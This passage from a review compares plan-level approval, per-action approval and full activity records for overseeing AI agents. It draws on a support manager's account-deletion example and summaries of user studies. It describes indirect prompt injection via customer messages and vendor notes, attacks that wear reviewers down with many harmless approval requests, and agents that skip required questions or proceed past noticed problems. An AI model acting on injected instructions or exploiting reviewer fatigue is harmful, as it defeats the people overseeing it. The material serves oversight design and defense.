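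The manager's misses would also share a cause. If she doesn't know about the empty login fields, she won't find the mistake in the query that builds the list, and she is hardly more likely to find it in the next ten calls that use the list. She even has some reason to treat those calls as settled, because she already approved the query.

Each prompt can also tire her and make her less alert for the next. At the rates in the tester study, a tired reviewer with a 5% chance of catching a problem would need four independent looks to match one look by a fresh reviewer with a 17% chance. The deletion command appears in only one prompt, so the 36 earlier prompts give her no additional chance to stop the deletion unless one of them happens to reveal what is wrong with the list. They may also make her less likely to read the command properly.

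*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource that approval requests use up. Its opening example compares a guard program that asks a person for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer clicks "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through, so the guard that asks more often has the worse outcome. The paper's results come from a model, not from tests with human reviewers, so they show what happens if people tire in this way but not how quickly they tire.

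*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An attacker who makes an agent ask its user thirty harmless questions may be able to get a harmful thirty-first request approved.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue. Bringing in a fresh reviewer would also make the reviews more independent, though colleagues, like aircrews, may share blind spots. A person and a program can also miss the same things. In the tester study, people refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it let through. The commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people to catch too.

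### Do people skim plans too?

The obvious objection to plan approval is that users will skim plans too. The six lines in the account example take less than half a minute to read, but a 3,000-word plan takes more than ten minutes, and someone who gets one for every task may start approving plans as automatically as commands. Shortening the plan doesn't fully solve this. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) points out that the details that add to a user's mental load also help her identify flaws.

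Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, came close to testing the objection. They had 214 people review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on those plans. Most plans had six steps, and three of the five contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Of 12 people interviewed separately, four read the plan first, five went mainly to the draft, and three used the plan only for reference. So most of the interviewees gave the plan little attention when they also had a finished text, even though most plans had only six steps. A manager who approves a plan before execution may read it more closely, because there is no finished work to look at.

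Some participants also had to answer questions about the plan. In the interviews, these questions often led people to inspect steps they had passed over, but it is unclear whether they helped people find errors. In the main experiment, people who had to identify the assumptions behind a step gave the most accurate feedback on average. But when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, these people had lower odds of being accurate than those who answered no such questions.

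In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft limited a spreadsheet agent's plans to seven one-sentence steps so that people could read and edit them easily. Their 24 participants took 10.4 minutes per task with planning and 8.8 minutes without it, and said that planning drew more of their attention to the tool. With planning, 37% of their new requirements came from answering questions the agent asked before showing a plan, and only 7% came from looking at the plan. Fourteen of the 24 left the first plan unchanged, which could mean that they read it and liked it or that they barely looked at it.

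Neither experiment varied the length of the plans. No published study seems to have measured how many planted errors people find as plans get longer, or after they have approved many plans in a row, so plan approval might hold people's attention mainly because they do it less often.

The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) put a lot of effort into drafting plans with the agent. Several then relied on the plan when they reviewed the finished work, because checking a plan is much easier than checking code. Relying on the plan saves attention only if the agent followed it.

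Even close reading can't always show which plan will work better. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) examines 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one, they chose a plan that answered a trivia question with a single web search over a plan with two smaller searches. The two-search plan worked every time. When a user tried the single search, it returned an irrelevant page, which a careful reader could not have predicted from the plan's text.

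## Which problems can a reviewer see in a plan, and which only at the step?

A reviewer can find a mistake in a plan only if the plan contains it. Much of what can go wrong with the account deletion is too small to appear in a six-line plan, or hasn't happened yet when the manager reads it. The table uses invented cases to show when she could first notice each kind of problem.

| Problem | Case from the account task | First chance to see it |
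|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | The manager wants the accounts closed but their invoices kept, and the agent intends to erase everything | The plan |
| Missing step | The agent makes no backup before it deletes | The plan |
| Bad order | The agent deletes the accounts first and then has no addresses for the notices | The plan |
| Wrong parameter, target or amount | The query looks for two months without activity instead of two years | The call that contains the query |
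| Harmful total made of acceptable steps | The agent deletes in small batches that together exceed a company limit | The plan, if it gives the total, or else the history of earlier batches |
| Something met during the work | A customer's message contains an instruction aimed at AI agents | The moment the agent opens the message |

### Faults in the plan itself

A plan puts the steps next to each other, so a bad order is fairly easy to spot. If line 5 deletes the accounts and line 6 sends the notices, the manager can see that the owners will be notified too late. If she were approving each step separately instead, she would see the deletion prompt first and have to remember that no notices had gone out.

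A missing step is harder to find because the reviewer has to compare the plan with what she thinks it should contain. It is even harder to find with step-level approval, since an agent that skips a backup won't ask for permission to make one.

A reviewer can miss a misunderstood goal if the plan only repeats the user's own words. The manager asked the agent to delete accounts, and in line 6 the agent states that it will delete the accounts. She would learn more from "permanently erase the accounts and their invoices". *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often agents should ask for confirmation, notes that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals rather than faulty execution. That is a good reason to review early, as long as the agent restates the goal in words the user could disagree with.

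People also don't know everything they want in advance. In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, users of the planning mode raised an average of 0.7 requirements after seeing the plan and 1.3 after seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet. Without planning, users raised 3.1 after seeing the changes. These were tasks like drawing up a household budget or picking a film, where the right result depends on the user's taste. The manager could also discover a requirement late, when she looks through the 4,812 accounts and recognizes a former customer that the sales team hopes to win back.

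### Wrong details in a single action

An argument is a value that the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a date or a recipient. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. If the plan correctly specifies two years but the query looks back only two months, rereading the plan won't reveal the error.

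An agent can still make many such errors when its plan is good. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents human-written plans for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano, the best of the three models tested, completed every part of the plan in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

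These were small, cheap models from 2025, and stronger ones should fail less often. Many of the failures were also harmless. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. An agent that gets stuck like this wastes time but doesn't delete anything, so we can't infer from the failure rate how many dangerous errors a plan review would miss.

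The approval prompt for a single action is the natural place to catch a wrong argument, but only if it shows the argument and the reviewer knows the right value. A reviewer can easily see that "two months" is wrong, but not that the condition on empty login fields is faulty.

### Acceptable steps with a forbidden total

Suppose the database can't handle large deletions, so the agent removes the accounts in batches of 500. A company rule says that the data protection officer must approve any deletion of more than 1,000 accounts. The third batch breaks the rule, but its prompt looks exactly like the prompts for the first two.

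*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment with problems of this kind. In its main example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions that an attacker hid in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows what is wrong.

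The researchers call a violation local if a reviewer can recognize it from the proposed call and its arguments, and cumulative if the reviewer has to relate the call to earlier events. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, which gave 960 decisions in total.

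| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| All of that, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log screen, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

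The researchers call the consequence screen the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It showed a quote of the user's restriction and a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether that broke the restriction, and could open the events behind the statement to check it.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when the full log replaced the short description, and by another 8.3 when the ledger reorganized that log. The adjusted estimate for the reorganization is a reduction of 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, so reorganizing the log may have had no effect.

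People using the ledger still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations and 7 of 40 local ones, compared with 29 and 10 for those using the log. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen. The researchers suspect that a single statement is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files.

People who used the ledger also refused more legitimate requests than people who saw only a short description, 17 of 120 compared with 10. These extra refusals would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rarer than in the experiment, in which they made up half of the total. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people refused at the same rates, those using the ledger would refuse about three more unsafe requests than those using the short description, and about 58 more legitimate ones. In practice the rates would probably change,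 since people who rarely see a violation may become less suspicious of all requests.

The ledger also needs a program that can work out where each file came from. The researchers built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and gives each new file the history of everything that went into it. If the agent makes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the recorded ancestry L follows this rule:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

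The new file's ancestry includes at least the ancestry of all its inputs, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This is cautious, but it keeps sensitive sources in the record. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier events.

When the monitor could block actions without asking anyone, the number of runs with unsafe effects, out of 120 with an attack, fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Both agents used small models, and the monitor had a complete record of their actions, which real products may not provide.

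This kind of screen could warn the manager that the third batch would bring the total to 1,500. It would not help with the empty login fields, because no company rule forbids deleting an account whose login field is empty.

### Problems that appear after approval

Line 3 requires the agent to read support cases. One customer's message looks like an ordinary complaint but also tells AI agents to send the customer list to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. The manager approved the plan before the agent opened the message, so she could not have objected to it.

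A website can cause similar trouble without targeting agents. Dark patterns are interface designs that deceive or pressure users, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues built imitation shopping, social media and video sites with 16 dark patterns and tested six agents on them (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025).

In one task, the shop slipped an extra item into the cart. A plan to find the product, add it to the cart and check out would have been correct, and nobody could have listed the extra item before the agent reached the cart. A cautious user could have added "check the cart before paying" to the plan, but she would have had to guess which precautions this shop required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and checked out anyway. In another task, both that model and DeepSeek V3 noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing information and left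 it alone because it was already ticked.

The researchers then asked 22 people to do half of the tasks themselves and supervise the other half by watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator, the most cautious of the six agents. People who worked alone avoided the pre-ticked box 33.3% of the time, and those who supervised the agent avoided it 80.0% of the time. For the extra item in the cart, the rates were 70% and 100%. Supervision raised the avoidance rate for ten of the patterns and lowered it for two. The rate for the other four was already 100%.

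Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a rate by roughly nine percentage points. The results were also partly due to Operator, which stopped to ask about the pre-ticked box. Supervisors often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which avoided the dark pattern whether or not they had seen it.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several supervisors looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulative claims about the others. When the site disguised important information, such as its terms for collecting data, only 33.3% of supervisors and 20.0% of people working alone avoided the trap.

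An approval prompt usually shows even less than a recording. Suppose the mail system in the account task has a pre-ticked box that subscribes every recipient to a newsletter. If the prompt at call 36 reads "Send notice to 4,812 recipients", the manager will approve it and sign up thousands of former customers. By then the box is on the page the agent has open, but she can't see it unless the prompt lists the form's settings.

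### Why people miss errors in a full record

A complete record of the agent's work contains many of the details that plans and prompts leave out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), mostly from Microsoft Research, tested how well people can use such a record. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, which displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

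In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan and follow its work. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but they didn't get the correct answer either.

A plan to look up the prices and compare them would have been sound. The agent had to guess only because it failed to find a number. The researchers observe that many of an agent's assumptions arise at points nobody can predict during planning. They also doubt that an agent should ask about every such choice, because the questions would overburden the user.

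In the second study, people judged finished answers using one of three summaries. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A plan also outlines a process, and users have trusted plausible but flawed plans too.

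For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. They compared this design with the ordinary record:

| | Ordinary record | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

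With 48 judgments per design, the gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments. The time saving is also uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the two designs look more alike than they would in everyday use.

The extra confidence may come from the green ticks next to completed requirements. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand, following the agent's own record, so a requirement that was wrongly marked as met in the record still got a tick.

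More checking doesn't necessarily help if people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although they found defects much more often in some tasks than in others. The manager could easily make the same mistake by opening ten accounts on the list, seeing that none has a login in the past two years, and feeling reassured. The useful check would be to count the accounts on the list that have no login date.

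### How much detail a plan should give

A more detailed plan can turn some errors in the steps into errors that a reader can see beforehand. Compare three ways to write line 2 of the manager's plan:

- List the accounts with no activity in the past two years.
- List the accounts whose last login is more than two years old, and count an empty login field as no login.
- The login field records all customer activity. List the accounts whose last login is more than two years old.

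The version that doesn't mention logins hides the agent's decision. The one that mentions empty fields gives the manager, or a colleague who knows the database, something to object to. The version that begins with a claim about the login field is just as detailed, but it presents a guess as a fact, so the manager may assume the agent has checked.

The line about empty fields is also nearly twice as long as the vague one. If the agent spelled out every decision behind its forty calls, few managers would read the whole plan. One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* called the agent's plans "far, far too detailed" and doubted that people needed them as long as the job got done.

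Language models tend to put too much detail in their plans. When Aghzal and colleagues compared model-written plans with human ones, the models' plans in ordinary language averaged 5.5 steps and the human plans averaged 3.0. The models left out only 4.2% of the human steps, but 29.4% of the models' steps matched nothing in the human plan. Some of the details were assumptions about a website that might be false.

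The models did better when they wrote plans in PDDL, a formal planning language in which the writer specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes. These plans averaged 4.4 steps, and only 15.4% of the steps had no human counterpart. But a support manager probably can't read PDDL, so someone would have to translate the plan for her.

Another option is to let reviewers choose how much detail to see. *When Should Users Check?* suggests grouping small actions into larger chunks that a user can open if something looks suspicious. To trace a known error through forty calls, a reviewer could check the state of the work halfway, then halfway through the faulty part, and so on. This takes about six checks instead of as many as forty, but it only helps once the reviewer has a reason to look.

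The agent can also mark its guesses. In the prototype by Kumar and colleagues, if the agent still needed an answer that the user hadn't given, it made an assumption and showed it in the plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The agent reviews a plan for ambiguities before executing it, and must ask the user about any consequential open choice before doing work that depends on the answer. Both methods work only if the agent recognizes that it is making a choice.

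The agent has a better chance of noticing such a choice if it looks at the data before it writes the plan. In the web experiment, agents completed more subgoals after they had explored the site once and planned again, although the new plans resembled the human ones less. The spreadsheet agent had read-only access to the workbook during planning. With similar access, the support team's agent could count the empty login fields first and ask in its plan, "1,900 accounts have no login date. Should I treat them as inactive?" The manager may not know the answer, but she would have a specific question for the person who runs the database.

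## What happened when experiments compared forms of approval?

A few researchers have given people different amounts of control over an agent and compared the results. The largest of these experiments, *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju), let people step in both before the agent started and while it worked.

### Editing the plan, checking the actions, or both

The 248 participants each worked through six errands with an assistant in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight. Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan. Some could check each action before it ran, and then let it proceed, give feedback or fill in the action themselves. There were four groups of 60 to 64 people. One could only edit the plan, one could only check actions,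 one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone saw the plan and said whether they trusted it, so the experiment tested the effect of being able to change a plan, not the effect of seeing one.

Half of the plans had a fault. The table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

| Errand | What was wrong | Neither | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
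| 1. Two currency trades | The plan put both trades in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card repayment | The plan didn't look up the full card number | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| 3. Television repair | No tool could carry out the plan's last step | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | Nothing | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| 5. Return flight | Nothing | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | The agent chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
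| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The software ran only one action per main step, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step in two, but roughly nine in ten of them failed, even though the tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step. People who could only check actions had no way to add the missing one, and all of them failed.

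The last step of the television plan was to notify the user. The assistant had no tool for sending notifications, and in the researchers' example run it submitted the repair request a second time instead. Someone reading the plan could have predicted a problem only by comparing it with the list of available tools. Someone checking each action would have seen the same repair request twice in a row.

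Editing did the most damage to the alarm plan, which was already correct. Its quality rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 5.0 to 4.3 among people who could only edit. Their success rate was 75%, compared with 95% for people who could not intervene. When the researchers left out the plans that editing had made worse, the 75% rose to 94%, so the edits seem to have caused most of the loss. One line of the plan read "Set the alarm for every day" although its details said Monday to Friday, and some people may have broken the plan while trying to fix this mismatch. Across all six errands, participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding (183) and splitting (126) combined. The researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the published averages may slightly understate the damage.

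The plan for the trip to Japan was sound and included a step where the assistant would show the user the possible itineraries and ask which one to take. The assistant usually skipped the question and picked the first itinerary, which didn't match the request. Having users check its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%, but more than three quarters of the users who could have refused the wrong itinerary still ended up with a wrong result. The proposed action identified the itinerary by its number, so users had to compare the itineraries with the request to see the mistake.

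Only three errands showed clear effects on success. Editing made success more likely on the currency trades and less likely on the alarms, and checking actions made it more likely on the trip. The differences between the averages were not statistically significant.

The failures also show how much a plan leaves out. Of the 717 runs that began execution with a plan given the top rating, 235 still went wrong. In nearly half of these, the assistant filled in a value incorrectly, such as the itinerary number. In almost as many, it failed to produce a valid action.

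### Trust in plans that could not work

The researchers expected that editing plans and checking actions would each improve both the results and people's ability to judge when to trust the agent. The data supported none of these four hypotheses.

To measure their judgment, participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. The average score was 0.50. Three of the six original plans had the top rating, so someone who trusted all six without reading them would also have scored 0.50.

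People trusted almost everything. In the group with no control, 89% trusted the currency plan, which then failed every time. One participant said they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for, which probably made people less likely to suspect faults.

However, the score is too harsh on people in the credit card errand. In the group with no control, 79% trusted that plan, and the researchers counted all of them as wrong because the plan lacked a step. But the question was about the outcome, and the assistant reached the correct result 78% of the time despite the missing step. The currency errand is therefore much stronger evidence of misplaced trust than the overall score.

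The three flawed plans were for the three errands that people in a pilot had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad plan from that of a risky task. Still, the prospect of losing money did not make most participants suspicious. They may have been less careful than in real life, because the money was imaginary and a correct result earned a bonus of only five pence.

Both kinds of control increased people's workload, as measured by a standard questionnaire. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while those who checked actions reported more effort and rated their own performance lower. The group that did both needed longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected thirty. Participants who could change nothing were the most confident, while editing lowered confidence in the plan and checking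 lowered confidence in the execution.

### Which findings survive a better agent

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, so its error rates are out of date. A current agent would make both currency trades without anyone splitting the step, because agents now routinely use several tool calls to carry out one step of a plan. It would also be less likely to fail after a clumsy edit.

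*The Intervention Paradox* (2026) offers a way to think about what changes when the agent improves. It concerns automated critics that interrupt agents, but its formula can also describe people:

ΔSuccess = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Intervening raises the success rate only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those runs that intervention rescues, and d is the share of runs that would otherwise succeed but that intervention spoils.

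Editing rescued 10% of the currency runs and spoiled about 21% of the alarm runs. If those rates held everywhere, editing would help only when more than 68% of runs were going to fail. Checking actions rescued about 18% of the failing Japan-trip runs and spoiled about 6% of the alarm runs, so at those rates it would help when more than 26% of runs were going to fail. These thresholds are rough, because they combine very different tasks, and the small loss from checking the alarm runs could be due to chance. But they show why the same habits can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. If an agent gets 95% of its plans right, most of the plans a user changes will already have been fine, unless she is good at picking out the bad ones.

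Unlike Horvitz's rule, the formula gives every failure the same weight, so it is a good reason to leave harmless steps alone but a poor reason to skip checking the deletion of the accounts. In the experiments behind *The Intervention Paradox*, r and d depended more on the agent than on the critic's accuracy, so the values from 2025 can't be assumed to hold for a new product.

The tendency to trust a plausible plan is more likely to last, since newer models write even more convincing text. It may also become harder to see in the data. If 95% of plans are good, someone who trusts all of them has a calibration score of 0.95 without being any better at noticing the flawed 5%. Future experiments will need to report separately how people judge flawed plans.

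### Four strategies on live websites

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for overseeing agents that operate websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and in how closely the user was involved. The 48 participants worked on the live web, where pages can change and agents run into things that a simulation would leave out.

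The agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but users' success at stopping such actions once they became visible did not improve as much.

The result doesn't show that planning makes people worse at supervising, because the researchers could measure success at stopping problems only when a problem had appeared. A strategy that prevents some problems also changes which ones are left. In an invented example with 100 tasks in each condition, users stop 80% of obvious problems and 20% of subtle ones, whether or not they have reviewed a plan, and the plan review prevents 20 of the obvious problems.

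| | No plan review | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems that appear | 30 | 10 |
| Subtle problems that appear | 10 | 10 |
| Problems that users stop | 26 of 40 (65%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Problems that get through | 14 | 10 |

The success rate falls from 65% to 50% even though the users are as alert as before. Fewer problems get through, so the plan review leaves users better off. If the review had prevented the subtle problems instead, the success rate would have risen, again without any change in the users. Randomly assigning people to strategies doesn't solve this, because it makes the people comparable but not the problems that remain. The number of problems that get through per task is a fairer measure because it reflects both prevention and correction.

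If a strategy prevents many problems, there are few left for studying how people respond. With 48 participants, estimates of how well they stopped problems are probably much less certain than estimates of how often problems occurred.

People's review of the plans may not fully explain the lower rate of problems, because an agent that writes down its steps may work more carefully even if nobody reads them. *Plan-Then-Execute* held this possible benefit constant, since every group's agent worked from a plan and the groups differed only in what users could do.

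Chen and colleagues conclude from what participants told them that stepping in depended both on the controls people had and on whether they recognized, while the agent was working, that a particular moment called for their judgment. This fits the trip to Japan, where participants could refuse the itinerary, give feedback or choose another route themselves, but a route number gave them little reason to stop and think.

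No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

### Taking part while the agent works

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tried to make such moments easier to recognize by building Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses as it works and explains what it has just done.

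A simpler first prototype, tested with eight participants, paused at every step, highlighted the cells it had changed and let people correct that step. People liked being able to follow the work, but they couldn't see from the highlighted cells how the agent had calculated the values. Five of the eight were reluctant to correct anything because they couldn't tell what would happen to the later steps. Participants also found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check.

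Pista therefore bundles small operations and pauses when it changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later work. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells the formula fills. If a formula fills 500 cells, the user checks one formula instead of 500 values. When a user's correction affects later steps, Pista creates a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two and go back to the original.

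The researchers then compared Pista with a version of the same agent that lacked these features, made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. Sixteen people used both versions on two financial tasks, each with five requirements.

| | Pista | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of a prompt | 12.9 words | 27.6 words |
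| Relevant points in people's explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The strongest result is in the last row. After using Pista, people could explain more about what the agent had done and how the formulas worked. They also wrote shorter prompts, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. The paper gives the average number of prompts as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, but both are below the ordinary version's 4.00. Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result.

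The evidence that people caught more errors is weaker. The difference is about one extra issue in every three sessions, and the count includes issues that the tool detected. Some of the benefit may also have come before execution, because Pista begins with an editable list of requirements and assumptions. Five participants said this list revealed discrepancies they would have missed. The study therefore supports combining planning with pauses, but it doesn't show how much the pauses contributed.

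Participants also trusted Pista more, and Sabouri and colleagues consider that trust earned, because people checked the work. But people met only about half of the requirements with either version. If trust rises and accuracy barely changes, some of the additional trust is probably misplaced. One participant said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" because they trusted Pista more. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly found that a clearer display made people more confident about wrong answers they had accepted.

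Pista pauses after each change, so its pauses work more like a series of checkpoints than like step-level approval. That suits a spreadsheet, where the user can return to an earlier version, but it would not suit the account deletion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. The manager could use pauses like these while the agent builds its list, but she would need a different kind of prompt before call 37.

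### Why the studies seem to disagree

Chen and colleagues found fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, whereas people who edited plans in an older experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute*, did no better on average. These findings are compatible because the older experiment measured only whether each run ended correctly. An agent can avoid problematic actions and still not finish the task, or take one that the user catches in time. To edit a plan, people also had to understand how the software would turn steps into actions, so an edit that looked sensible was risky.

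Even within one experiment, the choice of measure can change the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* also scored each run strictly, by whether the assistant's actions exactly matched a reference list. By that score, checking actions lowered success in the television errand from 44% to 12%. The rate was 42% when the scoring allowed harmless extra actions, such as an unnecessary search, so most of the apparent drop came from those actions.

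Control also affected how users felt differently in the two experiments with hands-on users. It lowered confidence in *Plan-Then-Execute*, while Pista's users felt more in control and trusted the agent more. Differences between the interfaces probably explain much of this. To replace an action in *Plan-Then-Execute*, people picked a function from a list and filled in its inputs by hand. Pista suggested questions and corrections, and let people undo their mistakes. Pista's participants could also compare both versions because they had used both. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people with no control never saw the alternative, and they may have felt confident because nothing had prompted them to look for errors.

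People's preference for one design is weak evidence that it produces better work. In the spreadsheet experiment by Kumar and colleagues, most people preferred to plan with the agent, but their finished workbooks were much like those they made without planning. With planning, they needed an average of 1.4 rounds of corrections instead of 2.2, and the model generated about a third less text. The researchers compared features such as tables, charts and expense categories but did not grade the workbooks for correctness, so planning could have prevented errors that the comparison missed.

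Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite other studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with human help than on their own. These results are compatible with the averages in *Plan-Then-Execute*, because human help is most valuable when the person has information the agent lacks, or when the agent gets stuck and can ask. In that study's errands, the request already contained most of what the assistant needed, and people mainly had to spot its mistakes.

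Despite their different methods, the studies show that people can have the right controls and still not use them, because nothing on the screen indicates a problem. Most participants let the wrong itinerary through, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

None of these experiments compared all three forms of approval using the same agent and the same errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect a problem, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much mental effort it takes and whether the task recovers afterwards. In the account example, researchers could leave the backup out of the plan in some runs and put "two months" into the query in others. Separate groups would review the plan, the individual calls or the finished list. Each group would also review some runs with no errors, to show how often people spoil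 good work. The researchers would count the accounts wrongly deleted and the minutes each reviewer took. Without such an experiment, any ranking of the three forms has to combine results from different agents, tasks and definitions of success.

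## How far do agents depart from the plan that was approved?

Approving a plan protects the manager only if the agent follows the six lines she read. An agent can depart from them in at least seven ways, and each can be harmless or serious.

| Kind of drift | A change the manager would probably accept | A change she would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | Skips line 1 because the database manual is already in its instructions | Sends no notices |
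| Added step | Makes a backup before deleting | Posts the customer list in a company-wide chat |
| Reordered steps | Writes the notice before it builds the list | Deletes the accounts before it notifies the owners |
| Substituted step | Reads login dates from a copy of the database because the original is slow | Puts a notice on the website instead of writing to each owner |
| Changed parameter | Sends the notices in batches of 100 instead of 500 | Looks for two months without activity instead of two years |
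| Wider scope | Also reads the billing records to find unpaid invoices | Also deletes inactive staff accounts |
| Replanning after an assumption fails | Waits an hour and tries again when the mail server refuses the notices | Deletes the accounts anyway |

We can separate useful adaptation from harmful drift by asking whether the person who approved the plan would have agreed to the change beforehand. That depends on the change's effect, not its size. An agent may rewrite half of its queries for speed and still produce the same list of accounts. But if it changes "years" to "months", it may delete thousands of active accounts.

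A measure that counts every difference from the plan will exaggerate the harm. For example, *StepBench* (2026) tests whether models can put the steps of a procedure back in order. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the exact order for 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Some of its wrong answers may still have worked, because steps that don't depend on each other can be done in any order.

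### Fifty steps in a row

Small risks of departing from the plan add up in the same way as small risks of error. If an agent follows the plan with probability p at each of n independent steps, the chance of a run with no departure is pⁿ. With p at 0.99 and 50 steps, that is only about 61%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

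H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step has a 99% chance of following the plan, half of all runs will have departed from it by step 69. At 99.9%, this takes 693 steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step allows much longer runs.

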